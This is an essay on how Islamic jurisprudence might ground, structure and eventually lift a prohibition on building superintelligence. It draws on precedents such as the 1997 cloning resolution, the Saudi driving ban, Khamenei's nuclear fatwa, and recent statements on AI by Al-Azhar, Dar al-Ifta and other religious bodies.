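| Ground of the prohibition | What would end it | Whether a greater benefit could lift it sooner |
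|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence endangers human life | good evidence that people can control it | yes, under Ibn al-Qayyim's rule |
| Building it leads people to surrender power | a reliable way to keep decisions with people | yes, under the same rule |
| Putting a machine in charge betrays the trust | nothing foreseeable | no, only necessity, and only if people can reverse it |
| A ruler has restricted a permitted act | the ruler withdraws the order | yes, if the ruler judges it so |

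### Scientific consensus and public consent

The *Statement on Superintelligence* also calls for a prohibition that could end once there is scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support. The scientific condition is quite close to the one for ending a ban based on danger. It is somewhat stricter, because a jurist could lift his ruling once he considered the harm rare, even if a sizeable minority of scientists still disagreed. Scientific consensus is irrelevant to a ban based on the trust. A Muslim who opposed machine government on principle could support the Statement's prohibition, but would have to object if both conditions were met and a government then put the machine in charge.

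Public support seems to correspond to *shura*, or consultation. Qur'an 42:38 praises people who conduct their affairs by consulting one another, and in 3:159 God tells the Prophet to consult his followers and, once he has decided, to trust in God. Before the battle of Uhud, the Prophet wanted to stay inside Medina, but he marched out because most of his companions preferred to. Three years later, at Hudaybiyya, he made a treaty with the Meccans that many companions disliked.

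Jurists draw different lessons from these events. Many classical jurists thought that a ruler should consult others but could follow his own judgement afterwards, while many modern writers hold that the majority's view binds him. Jurists also disagree about whom he has to consult. Classical writers usually had scholars and leading figures in mind. But according to a report about the choice of the third caliph, Abd al-Rahman ibn Awf asked people throughout Medina, including women in their homes, which is much closer to a public vote.

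Even on the broadest reading, consultation helps a community choose among lawful options and cannot make a forbidden act lawful, so it differs from the Statement's second condition. If superintelligence were forbidden because it endangered life, a referendum in its favour would not make it lawful. Public opposition would not make building it a sin if it were safe and permitted, although a ruler could still restrict it.

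The law on individual rights may be a closer match for public consent. An owner can let a neighbour use his land, and a creditor can forgive a debt. By analogy, people could agree to bear the loss of jobs or income that superintelligence might cause. They cannot waive the protection of their own lives, because a man's permission does not make it lawful to kill him. Public consent could therefore settle the economic objection to superintelligence but not the objection about extinction, and people who have not yet been born cannot consent.

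### Human cloning

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists, prohibited human cloning in 1997, before anyone had made it work. *Human Cloning through the Eyes of Muslim Scholars*, an article by the bioethics scholar Mohammed Ghaly, examines two conferences that Muslim scholars and scientists held after researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. The second was the Academy's session in Jeddah, which ended on 3 July. In the resulting resolution, *Human Cloning* (1997), the Academy noted that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet applied the technique to human beings.

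The council reasoned that God had honoured people, made them His regents on earth and given them a nature that nobody should change. It cited the five objectives of sharia and warned against damaging parenthood, marriage and the family. It also wrote that technical possibility alone does not make it lawful to apply a discovery. Islamic Law Blog's *Does Islamic Law Support Human Cloning?* (2019) notes that the council cited mainly the Qur'an and only one hadith.

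The council held that cloning is not creation, even in part, and it did not accuse scientists of playing God. IslamQA's *Islamic Fiqh Academy*, an account of a similar debate among jurists, compares the technician to a farmer, who sows the seed but does not create the plant. A jurist who accepted this argument would have little reason to accuse AI companies of imitating God.

The prohibition covers splitting a human embryo, transferring the nucleus of an adult's cell into an egg, and any other method of multiplying human beings. The council permitted cloning and genetic engineering in microbes, plants and animals if they serve the public interest and prevent harm. It asked Muslim countries to pass laws to keep foreign institutes from using their territory for cloning experiments, and to fund other biological research so that the Muslim world would not remain dependent on outsiders. A ban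 on superintelligence that allowed medical AI and Arabic language models could follow this plan closely.

The council set no condition for ending the ban on cloning people. This seems to have been deliberate, because the council had reviewed the recommendations of a seminar held in Casablanca two weeks earlier. According to a blog post, *Human cloning in balance of religion* (2017), some participants wanted a complete prohibition, while others thought useful exceptions might become possible case by case. The council adopted no such exceptions. Its concern about family ties would also remain if the technique improved, since a healthy clone would still lack a father and mother in the usual sense.

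The ban on human cloning has lasted, but it has not been seriously tested. Nobody has credibly demonstrated cloning a person, and few governments or companies wanted to. When the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning in March 2005, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Morocco supported it, while other Muslim-majority states, including Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Indonesia, abstained. Much of the international debate was about cloning embryos for medical research rather than to produce babies.

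The council could foresee from the definition of cloning how it would affect lineage, whereas the danger of superintelligence depends on disputed predictions. Biologists can also tell a human cell from a plant cell more easily than anyone can tell when an AI system has become superintelligent.

### Women driving in Saudi Arabia

The Saudi ban on women driving shows how a prohibition based on blocking the means can end. Its supporters objected to what they thought driving would lead to and did not consider driving itself a sin. The New Arab's *Saudi religious authorities back women driving, contradicting years of strict opposition* reports that Abdel Aziz bin Baz, a former Grand Mufti, thought driving would lead to promiscuity. Saleh al-Fawzan, another senior scholar, argued that women would have to uncover their faces to see the road.

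The ban on women driving applied only in Saudi Arabia. Jordan's fatwa office declared in fatwas it published online in 2010 that women may drive (General Iftaa' Department, *Regarding Women Driving Cars*, 2025). Saudi scholars could also have examined at any time what happened when Muslim women drove in Amman and Cairo.

In September 2017 King Salman ordered an end to the ban on women driving, and women could get licences from June 2018. His order, translated in iNFOnews' *Text of Saudi king's royal decree on women driving*, is unusually direct about the likelihood of harm. The king cites the view of most of the Council of Senior Scholars, the country's highest religious body, that driving is permitted in principle. He dismisses the objections as having "no predominance of thought", a literal translation of the Arabic term for dominant probability, the standard that Shafi'is and Hanafis tend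 to require before they block a means.

That standard is a little surprising in Saudi Arabia, where most scholars are Hanbalis and could have blocked a less likely harm. A defender of superintelligence could cite the order as a recent official precedent for ignoring a 10 percent risk.

However, the king still took unlikely harms into account. The scholars had approved driving on condition that there were legal and regulatory safeguards against the feared results, even improbable ones. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia women's driving ban ends provide parity* (2017) quotes a version in which the safeguards are meant "to avoid that which leads to what is forbidden". Traffic police and driving tests can provide safeguards on the road, but developers of superintelligence would have to show that any safeguard could work. A critic could cite the order to demand this even from someone who thinks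 disaster unlikely.

The Council of Senior Scholars tried to reconcile the new ruling on women driving with the old ones. It said in Arab News' *Decree allowing women to drive is 'landmark'* that earlier fatwas had weighed benefits and harms, and that no scholar had forbidden driving in itself. Abdullah al-Turki, a member, told the Saudi Gazette that social studies had found no harm in letting women drive. Another member, Abdullah al-Munie, said that a ruler may choose whatever serves the public interest.

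This is legally consistent, but it is hard to believe that the facts about driving changed in 2017. The main change was in what the government wanted. The New Arab observes that the reversal risked making the clerics look as if they simply obeyed their rulers. A ban on superintelligence could end the same way, with a council ruling that the danger was never predominant just as the state became ready to build. That mistake would be much harder to correct than one about driving, where a government that found harm could stop issuing licences the next day.

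### Khamenei and nuclear weapons

Ali Khamenei's prohibition of nuclear weapons is the precedent that comes closest to a ban on superintelligence in the size of the danger it addresses. In April 2010 he sent a message to a disarmament conference in Tehran. Iran Data Portal's *Review of Khamenei's Fatwa Banning Nuclear Weapons*, a translation of an Iranian news agency's article, describes the message as repeating a fatwa against using nuclear weapons. Iran's representative then forwarded the message to the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, according to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 20 April 2010* (2010).

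Sources disagree on whether Khamenei also prohibited making the bomb. In *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, Khosro Isfahani (2026), a critic of the Iranian government, calls the ruling a narrow ban on use that officials falsely presented as a ban on the weapon. But the International Crisis Group quotes Khamenei as saying that making and stockpiling atomic bombs is wrong "because using them is forbidden based on religion". On that reasoning, building the bomb is forbidden because it is a means to a use that is forbidden in itself.

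A jurist could apply the same structure to superintelligence, but it has the same weakness. Under Ibn al-Qayyim's rule, a benefit such as deterrence might permit a state to build a bomb that it still could not lawfully use. Ibn al-Qayyim was Sunni, so his rule does not bind Shia jurists, but they also make exceptions when interests conflict.

The ruling's legal form is uncertain too. The National's *Did Ali Khamenei's nuclear fatwa die with him* (2026) notes that the ruling has no clear public text and would keep its authority only if a successor reaffirmed it. Naqvi, in *The atomic fatwa*, distinguishes a fatwa from a *hukm*, a decree by which a ruling jurist commands the state. Some Iranian defenders of the prohibition have argued that it was both, and that it expressed a basic rule of Islam rather than a temporary judgement about Iran's interests. Eisenstadt and Khalaji (2011), in *Nuclear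 Fatwa*, stressed that Iranian leaders can revise such rulings when circumstances change.

Iranian officials have been inconsistent about whether a leader's fatwa binds the state. In 1989 Khamenei's predecessor, Ruhollah Khomeini, called for the death of the novelist Salman Rushdie. RUSI's *To Be or Not to Be* recounts that after Khomeini died, Iranian diplomats spent years arguing that his fatwa bound believers but not the state, and that the government agreed in 1998 not to pursue it. The government later presented Khamenei's fatwa to foreign negotiators as a firm guarantee.

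The question became urgent when American and Israeli forces killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Twelver Shia jurists generally do not let a believer start following a dead *marja*, though many let his existing followers continue if a living one approves. Shabtab News' *What happens to Khamenei's nuclear fatwa after his death* (2026) reports that Mojtaba avoided the subject in his first message. In March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that fatwas depend on the jurist who issues them, according to NDTV's *Iran's Stance On Nuclear Weapon Development Is Unchanged Says Foreign Minister*.

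Pressure to change course grew in the autumn. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the leader, said the country had to revisit its defence doctrine and consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Tehran Times, *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*). Ten days later a senior officer, Mohammad Jafar Asadi, suggested that rulings on making nuclear weapons could change over time. He added that only qualified jurists can decide, and that one jurist may call an act obligatory where another discourages it (Shafaq News, *Iranian general*).

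The Times of Israel's *Iran says its allies, China and Russia, oppose change in nuclear doctrine* reports that Mojtaba Khamenei has issued no decree overturning his father's ruling. But on 5 December Araghchi told a forum in Doha that the decree "belonged to the late supreme leader", and that Iranians were now legitimately asking whether to change the doctrine. The National's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026) quotes his practical reason, that membership of the treaty had not protected Iran's nuclear programme from attack.

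Nuclear weapons are as destructive as they were in 2010, but going without them now appears more dangerous. A state that gave up superintelligence on religious grounds could come under the same pressure to reconsider if a rival attacked it, and a ruling from a single jurist might not outlive him.

### The supposed Ottoman ban on printing

Critics of Muslim jurists often tell a story in which Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and the Ottoman Empire fell behind Europe because its scholars feared a new machine. An opponent of a ban on superintelligence could cite this story as a warning.

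The evidence for this story is weak. The historian Kathryn Schwartz traced it through later European writers and found no reliable proof that either sultan issued a general ban. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenians and Greeks later opened presses there. When Ibrahim Müteferrika asked to print books in Ottoman Turkish in the 1720s, the empire's chief mufti approved, and the sultan permitted him to print nonreligious works. Historians also attribute the slow spread of printing to the small market for printed books and the strength of the manuscript trade.

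The supposed ban on the printing press provides no ruling whose reasoning a jurist could compare with a ban on superintelligence. Even if the ban had existed, the two cases would differ, because a printing press cannot act on its own or kill everyone, and its benefits were already visible in Europe.

### The closest precedent

Superintelligence most resembles nuclear weapons, at least if the case against it is that it is dangerous. In both cases the feared harm is mass death, states see a military advantage in building the technology, and one country's restraint does not protect it from the others. The comparison fails because the bomb's effects are well known and depend on someone deciding to use it, while the effects of superintelligence are disputed and could begin during training.

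If the case rests on the trust, cloning is the closer comparison, because the Fiqh Academy appealed to humanity's place on earth as well as to practical harm. The Academy's resolution is also a better legal model, because a resolution by jurists from several schools does not lapse when one of them dies, and its text separates what is prohibited from the neighbouring research that it permits. A similar resolution on superintelligence would also have to state which ground supports which part of the ban, which the cloning resolution does not do. Jurists could then lift the part based on danger when the evidence justified it, without appearing to approve of machine government.

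Jurists would have good reason to lift a ban on superintelligence slowly. South Africa built a small nuclear arsenal and dismantled it around 1990, so a state that abandons a nuclear prohibition can sometimes return to it. But if jurists lifted the ban on superintelligence too early and a system escaped control, they could restore the ruling, but it might be impossible to enforce.

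## What Al-Azhar and other religious authorities have said

No Muslim authority is known to have prohibited superintelligence by name, as jurists have done with human cloning and nuclear weapons. Religious institutions have forbidden particular uses of AI, attached conditions to others, and asked governments to regulate the technology. Some religious leaders have warned that AI could endanger humanity, but they have not concluded that people should stop building it. A government could prohibit its development without a fatwa, because Islamic law lets a ruler restrict acts that are otherwise permitted.

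### Al-Azhar

Al-Azhar, a mosque and university founded in Cairo in the tenth century, is probably the most respected centre of Sunni learning. Its Grand Imam, Ahmed Al-Tayeb, also chairs the Muslim Council of Elders, a body of scholars based in Abu Dhabi. He discussed AI with Amina Mohammed, the UN Deputy Secretary-General, on 28 June 2026 (Muslim Council of Elders, 2026).

Al-Tayeb said that excessive reliance on AI is already harming critical thinking and creativity. He feared that human dignity would decline if AI had no ethical framework, and that a few people in control of it could influence the fate of nations. "If ethics are absent," he said, "scientific progress itself becomes a source of danger to humanity." He thought the world should ask who will regulate AI, by what values, and who will answer for the results.

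He did not call for a ban. He described scientific progress as essential and offered Al-Azhar's help with any international effort to make AI serve people instead of controlling them. His worry about control by a few could support prohibiting superintelligence. It could also support sharing the technology among more countries, but sharing would not help if nobody could control it.

Al-Tayeb made these remarks to a visiting official and didn't place any act in one of the five legal classes. A formal position would more likely come from Al-Azhar's Council of Senior Scholars or its Islamic Research Academy.

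He used stronger language in an earlier speech, apparently the one he gave at the Arab Media Summit in Dubai in 2025. According to the Muslim Council of Elders, he warned that AI without safeguards could become a force that threatens humanity itself. That comes close to the fear of extinction in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. But he was discussing AI in general, and he also warned of hegemony and cultural domination, so he may have been more concerned with people's values than their survival. He asked experts and lawmakers to protect the technology from misuse.

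In the same speech, Al-Tayeb said that he and the late Pope Francis had begun an international document on the ethics of AI. He later told a summit in Rome that Al-Azhar, the Vatican and the Muslim Council of Elders were drafting a Global Charter on the subject, according to Ahram Online's *World silence on Gaza a 'betrayal of human conscience'*. The charter would follow the Document on Human Fraternity, which he and Francis signed in 2019. National Catholic Register's *Will There Be a Joint Catholic–Muslim Document on AI?* credits that document with inspiring a prize and an interfaith centre in Abu Dhabi. A similar charter on AI would probably influence opinion without creating legal duties.

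Mohammed said at the June meeting that the UN was formally launching its dialogues on AI at Al-Azhar and would then take them to other religious and cultural institutions. Eight days later the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, though it is unclear whether this was part of the same series. Gulf News' *Muslim Council of Elders joins UN-led global dialogue in Geneva* reports that the Council's general adviser, Mohamed Abdelsalam, used the event to call for a global framework based on justice, responsibility, transparency and human dignity. He said work on the Global Charter was continuing.

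The Council and the ethics foundation Globethics also held a session for religious leaders and technologists in Geneva that week, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In October one of the Council's directors, Mohammed Bahr, spoke at a symposium on law and religion at Brigham Young University in Utah. Al Bayan reports that the Council called there for religious leaders to have a larger part in global policy on AI and climate change. These later statements, like the June one, are about who should take part in governing AI, and none of them proposes a limit on how capable AI may become.

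Other officials at Al-Azhar have raised narrower concerns. In July 2026 the head of the Islamic Research Academy listed atheism, modernity and surrender to the claims of AI among the main new problems of belief, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. Al-Azhar's media centre has also condemned fake videos in which Al-Tayeb appears to advertise medicines. In a statement carried by the Egyptian news site El Balad, it called the videos fraud and promised legal action.

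### Egypt's Dar al-Ifta

Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa office, has gone further than Al-Azhar in forbidding particular uses of AI. The Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, ran Al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy before he took over Dar al-Ifta in 2024, so the two institutions have much in common. They are still separate, and a fatwa from Dar al-Ifta is not a ruling by Al-Azhar.

Its best-known ruling on AI is against relying entirely on the technology to interpret the Qur'an. Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* attributes this to a statement by Ayyad, while Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* calls it a fatwa. Ayyad wanted to protect the text from conjecture and told Muslims to consult established commentaries or trusted scholars. The ruling would presumably let a scholar use AI to search those commentaries.

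The office has also forbidden using AI to depict the events of the Day of Judgement. According to El Balad, it reasoned that such images distort matters known only through revelation and replace what the viewer had imagined with a picture built from the program's data. This is the strictest of the office's known rulings on AI because it uses the word for "forbidden", but it prohibits a kind of picture, not the program that makes it.

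In another fatwa, the office told a questioner not to rely on AI applications for religious rulings. It acknowledged that some programs match human experts at certain tasks, but said none yet has a mufti's flexibility and range of knowledge. Like Shawqi Allam's four grounds, this reason would not hold for a superintelligent system.

In *Resolving Family Issues*, an essay on AI and the Muslim family, Ayyad adds the more durable objection that a machine is not accountable in the way a mufti is. He calls a fatwa a trust and cites Qur'an 4:58, the verse on which Ibn Taymiyya based his treatise on government. A jurist could combine Ayyad's argument with Ibn Taymiyya's use of the verse to argue that a machine may not govern, though Ayyad applies the verse only to fatwas.

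The essay opens with a teenager asking whether the Prophet would use AI if he were alive. Ayyad replies that the Prophet taught Muslims to use the means available to them for people's good and within the law. He cites the hadith in which the Prophet tells his companions that they know more about their worldly affairs. This hadith is commonly linked to the Prophet's advice about pollinating date palms. Ayyad concludes that the Muslim family "does not need less technology" but better guidance in using it.

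Ayyad's advice is good for a family whose son consults a chatbot about his parents' marriage, but it is harder to extend to superintelligence because he assumes that people will decide what the technology does. He also quotes the maxim against harm and reciprocal harm, but when he applies it to technologies that spread misinformation or invade privacy, he recommends caution, not prohibition.

Dar al-Ifta's international network of fatwa authorities met in Cairo on 12 and 13 August 2025 to discuss how to train muftis in the age of AI. Delegates from more than eighty countries agreed on sixteen recommendations, listed in Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025). The delegates called for strict ethical frameworks for the responsible use of AI, including truthfulness, privacy, and the rejection of any falsification or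 incitement that could undermine security and stability. They also described scientific progress as divinely ordained and wanted scholars to build their own AI tools.

Ayyad (2025), in *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, adds that the conference produced a Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence. The article describes the conference as a past event but appeared a month before it opened, so it is better evidence of what the organisers planned than of what happened. The Cairo Charter concerns muftis' use of AI, so the Riyadh Charter, which requires human control of AI systems, is more relevant to superintelligence.

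In its seventh recommendation, the conference asked fatwa authorities to set up research programmes on "tomorrow's issues", such as emerging technologies and cyber warfare, so that jurists would have rulings ready. This recommendation could matter more than the Cairo Charter, because superintelligence is an obvious candidate for such a programme.

### Shia authorities

The Shia clergy's main centres of learning are Qom in Iran and Najaf in Iraq. Pimentel reports in *Chat GPMufti* that the Qom Seminary has partnered with the city's leading AI research centre, and that prominent clerics support using AI to help issue fatwas. In 2023 Mohammad Ghotbi, who headed a technology organisation in Qom, told the Financial Times that AI could not replace senior clerics but might help them issue a fatwa in five hours instead of fifty days. Sunni muftis take a similar view of AI, and neither view addresses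 superintelligence.

Ali Khamenei discussed advanced AI as a matter of national power. In August 2024 he told Iran's cabinet that the country had to master the deep layers of the technology, because the countries leading the field might one day create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to stop others from advancing. A treaty against superintelligence would need inspectors, and an Iranian official could use this speech to present them as agents of a foreign monopoly. To answer that, supporters would have to show that the treaty restricted the leading countries as firmly as everyone else.

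No ruling from Najaf on superintelligence is known either. Senior jurists there answer their followers' questions in writing, often briefly, so a reply on the subject could exist without having attracted attention abroad.

If a *marja* did want to stop the technology, he could cite a precedent from 1891. The shah of Iran had granted a British businessman a monopoly on the country's tobacco. A decree in the name of Mirza Hasan Shirazi, the leading *marja* of the time, compared using tobacco to making war on the Hidden Imam, the leader whose return Twelver Shia Muslims await. Huge numbers of Iranians gave up smoking, reportedly even in the shah's household. The shah cancelled the monopoly within weeks, and the ban ended.

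Shirazi had no police to enforce his decree, and he did not claim that tobacco was sinful in itself. The decree shows that a jurist can temporarily prohibit an otherwise permitted act for a political purpose if enough believers obey him. A boycott of superintelligence would be much harder, because the people who build it, finance it or supply its electricity would have to take part, and few of them are Shia Muslims.

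### Indonesia, Malaysia and Turkey

Indonesia has more Muslims than almost any other country, and its leading religious bodies are independent of the state. In September 2023 scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, the largest Muslim organisation there, decided at a national conference that Muslims may not treat AI's answers to religious questions as a guide to practice. The Indonesian Ulema Council advises believers and the government, and issues fatwas on matters from vaccines to social media. Its fatwas become law only if the state adopts them.

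Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* concludes that AI may support a mufti but never replace him. This is university guidance, not a decision of the national fatwa committee. Malaysia is unusual because a fatwa there can acquire legal force. Once the Federal Territories publish a fatwa in their gazette, it binds Muslim residents, and defying it can be an offence. The states have similar laws.

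Malaysia's Federal Court limited the reach of gazetted fatwas in June 2025, which makes them less useful for outlawing superintelligence. The court ruled that a fatwa from the state of Selangor against the women's group Sisters in Islam could not bind the company through which the group operated, because a company cannot profess a religion. A gazetted fatwa might therefore bind a Muslim engineer but not the laboratory that employed her, and it would not apply to her non-Muslim colleagues.

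Turkey's religious authority, the Diyanet, is a department of a secular state, so its fatwas guide believers but do not bind courts. It is not known to have ruled on superintelligence, but its 2017 advice on digital currencies is a possible model. It advised that buying and selling them was not appropriate at that time, because they were open to speculation, useful to criminals and outside state supervision. A jurist could similarly advise against building superintelligence for now, without claiming that God has forbidden it forever.

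### Firm rulings on narrow questions

Religious authorities have used stricter language about small matters than about large ones. The Muslim World League, based in Mecca, held an event with representatives of major American AI companies during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. According to Arab News' *Muslim World League hosts New York event on ‘AI for all’*, the participants recommended that the UN Alliance of Civilizations, which promotes understanding between cultures, write a code of ethics for AI. They also discussed AI-generated content that encourages hatred and violence. The League plans to open an AI laboratory.

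| What the statement does | Issuer and date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids a use | Dar al-Ifta, on interpreting the Qur'an, depicting the Day of Judgement and seeking fatwas (dates uncertain) | fatwas |
| Permits AI on conditions | International Islamic Fiqh Academy, May 2025 | resolution |
| Asks for ethical rules or regulation | fatwa authorities in Cairo, August 2025 | conference recommendations |
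| | Al-Tayeb, June 2026 | remarks at a meeting |
| | Muslim World League, September 2026 | conference recommendation |
| Asks for a prohibition of superintelligence | no known authority | none |

The *Canadian Muslim Journal* editorial that backed global limits on superintelligence does not belong in the table, because its editors are commentators, not a religious authority. The latest known statement from an Egyptian religious body is also about a particular use of AI. On 1 December 2026, Al-Shorouk reported that the head of the Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs had said AI tools are not an approved religious reference or a standard for legal judgement.

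A ruling in Persian, Turkish or Indonesian could exist without drawing attention in Arabic or English. Al-Azhar or the Fiqh Academy is less likely to have prohibited superintelligence without anyone noticing, since news outlets in several languages report what they say about AI.

### Why nobody seems to have ruled on superintelligence

The simplest explanation is that muftis answer the questions people ask them. Egyptians have asked whether they may consult a chatbot about their religious duties or watch a computer-generated Day of Judgement. Fazal notes that jurists similarly addressed the telegraph once it was carrying reports of the new moon. Superintelligence does not yet affect ordinary life in this way.

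That explains the silence of individual muftis better than that of councils. The Fiqh Academy ruled on human cloning before anyone had done it, and the fatwa authorities in Cairo asked for research on future technologies. Timing may partly explain the councils' silence. The Academy adopted its resolution on AI in May 2025, five months before the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, and legislators did not introduce bills against the technology until September 2026.

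Many Muslim leaders also fear falling behind on AI more than going too far with it. ABNA's *Malaysian PM* reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in a speech in the Indian city of Calicut that the Islamic world cannot remain passive about AI, because ignorance would leave Muslim societies open to outside influence. Anwar is a politician, not a mufti, but scholars hear this argument constantly and often make it themselves. A jurist who has spent years urging young Muslims to learn about AI might worry that banning any part of it would send them the opposite message.

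Religious institutions are also adopting AI. In November 2026 Ayyad congratulated Egypt's Ministry of Religious Endowments on opening an AI centre, and El Balad reports that he mentioned Hasin, a fatwa platform that Dar al-Ifta is preparing. A ban on superintelligence would still allow such tools. But adopting them means that the institutions' technical advisers are mostly people who build helpful programs, and who may not bring up the danger of losing control of AI.

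Official muftis may also hesitate to contradict their governments. The Egyptian state appoints the country's Grand Mufti, the Turkish state pays the staff of the Diyanet, and Saudi Arabia's senior scholars changed their position on women driving when the king changed his. A fatwa against superintelligence would embarrass a Gulf government that had invested in an American AI laboratory. There is no direct evidence that this has kept anyone quiet, and some scholars may doubt that superintelligence is possible. Chaudhary attributes forecasts of superintelligence to "the most enthusiastic (or fearful) proponents".

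### How a ruler can restrict a permitted act

Under Islamic law, a government that considered superintelligence too dangerous could prohibit it without waiting for a ruling from its muftis. Qur'an 4:59 tells believers to obey God, the Messenger and "those in authority among you". Jurists generally conclude that a ruler can require or forbid an act that God left optional. The Fiqh Academy relied on this power in 1993, when it ruled that Muslims must follow traffic regulations that do not contradict Islamic law. God has not specified which side of the road to drive on, but once the state has chosen one, a Muslim who ignores the rule commits a sin and may also be fined.

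The ruler has to use this power for the public good. Article 58 of the Mejelle makes a ruler's treatment of his subjects depend on their welfare, and al-Shafi'i reportedly compared a ruler to the guardian of an orphan, who may manage the child's property only for the child's benefit. Many later Shafi'is held that people must obey an order in private as well as in public if it serves a general benefit, but that other orders require only outward obedience, to avoid disorder. On this view, an engineer who accepted that a ban on superintelligence protected the public would be forbidden to work on superintelligence even in secret.

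A state that wanted to use the power could proceed as follows:

1. It asks scientists what makes the technology dangerous, and jurists whether preventing that danger is a genuine public interest.
2. It chooses an act that inspectors can identify, such as training an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power.
3. It prohibits that act by law for everyone in its territory, including companies and non-Muslims.
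4. It sets a penalty. Islamic law calls this *ta'zir*, a punishment that the texts do not fix and that the authorities may therefore determine.
5. It says what evidence would end the restriction.

The law would not declare that God forbids building superintelligence, so the government would not have to settle the schools' dispute over how probable a harm must be. A Hanafi who thought a 10 percent chance of extinction too low for a fatwa could still accept the law. Many jurists recognise a maxim that a ruler's decision ends disagreement in practice on questions where several opinions are legitimate.

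Courts in Muslim-majority countries have accepted similar reasoning. Egypt's constitution makes the principles of sharia the main source of legislation. In 1996 the country's Supreme Constitutional Court upheld an education minister's ban on face veils in state schools. It held that where no text is certain in both authenticity and meaning, the state may reason for itself about what serves the public. No text deals with superintelligence, so a law against it would probably be easier to defend under this test than the face veil ban was.

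A government could also discourage the technology without criminalising it. In 1923 Egypt's legislature tried to stop child marriage, which classical jurists allowed, by telling officials not to register marriages, and courts not to hear most disputes about them, if the bride was under 16 or the groom under 18. The marriages themselves remained valid. A state could similarly refuse to enforce contracts to finance a superintelligence project or supply it with chips. The project would still be lawful in theory, but investing in it would be very risky.

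Shia theorists justified a similar power with a different argument. Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr, a jurist from Najaf whom Saddam Hussein's government executed in 1980, described an area of law that the texts deliberately leave open, where a legitimate ruler may forbid or require otherwise permissible acts so that society can respond to new conditions. One of his examples was people's growing power over nature. A person was once allowed to cultivate as much unused land as he liked because nobody could cultivate very much, but with machines a few people could take nearly all of it, so a ruler might need to set limits. This is a promising precedent for restricting AI because al-Sadr thought a change in technical power could itself justify a restriction.

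Ruhollah Khomeini claimed even broader powers for the state. In January 1988 he wrote that an Islamic government could temporarily prevent any practice, even the pilgrimage to Mecca, if it was contrary to the interests of Islam. An Iranian leader who accepted this could immediately impose or lift a ban on superintelligence.

### Objections to the ruler's power

Some jurists object that a ruler who bans a lawful act is taking God's place. Qur'an 5:87 tells believers not to forbid the good things that God has made lawful. Qur'an 9:31 criticises people who took their rabbis and monks as lords beside God, and a hadith explains that people did this by following them when they forbade what was lawful and permitted what was forbidden. The usual reply is that the ruler orders people not to do something without claiming that God has forbidden it. The caliph Umar made the same distinction when he told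 Hudhayfa to divorce his Jewish wife but denied that the marriage was forbidden.

Some critics rejected this reply when Tunisia outlawed polygamy in 1956. They said that a ruler may restrict a permitted act in particular cases or for a time, but may not permanently abolish what the Qur'an explicitly allows. Their objection has less force against a ban on superintelligence, because no text explicitly allows it. It is permitted only by the general presumption that things are allowed. A ban that ended when people could control the technology would also be temporary, at least in principle.

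The danger of abuse is a more serious problem. In 1633 the Ottoman sultan Murad IV banned tobacco and closed Istanbul's coffeehouses, where people gathered to smoke and talk politics. He had smokers executed. People went on smoking after his death, and within about two decades the empire's chief mufti, himself a smoker, ruled that tobacco was lawful. Abd al-Ghani al-Nabulusi, a Hanafi scholar from Damascus who died in 1731, argued in its defence that a sultan's wish cannot make a permitted thing forbidden without support in the law.

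A modern government could misuse a ban on superintelligence in the same way. It might define the technology so loosely that officials could seize an opposition newspaper's computers, or exempt its own army and leave the danger in place. A precise definition, a court to hear appeals, and inspectors who also visit military sites would reduce these risks. Jurists who compare the ruler to an orphan's guardian have good reason to ask for such checks, because a judge can dismiss a guardian who uses the child's money for himself.

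Muslims also disagree about who "those in authority" are in Quran 4:59. Some early commentators thought the phrase meant scholars, and others thought it meant rulers or military commanders. Twelver Shia commentators traditionally apply it to the Imams, so a Shia Muslim who rejects Khomeini's theory may obey an ordinary government for the sake of order without believing that God commands it. Such a person would see a ban on superintelligent AI as only a state law, which may be enough because the police could still enforce it.

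The same power would let a government order people to build superintelligence. But nearly all jurists accept that obedience has a limit. According to a hadith, a commander appointed by the Prophet became angry with his men, had them light a fire and ordered them to walk into it. They hesitated, and the Prophet later said that if they had entered it they would never have come out, because obedience is due only in what is right. An engineer convinced that a project would probably kill people could cite this hadith to refuse a government's order to work on it.
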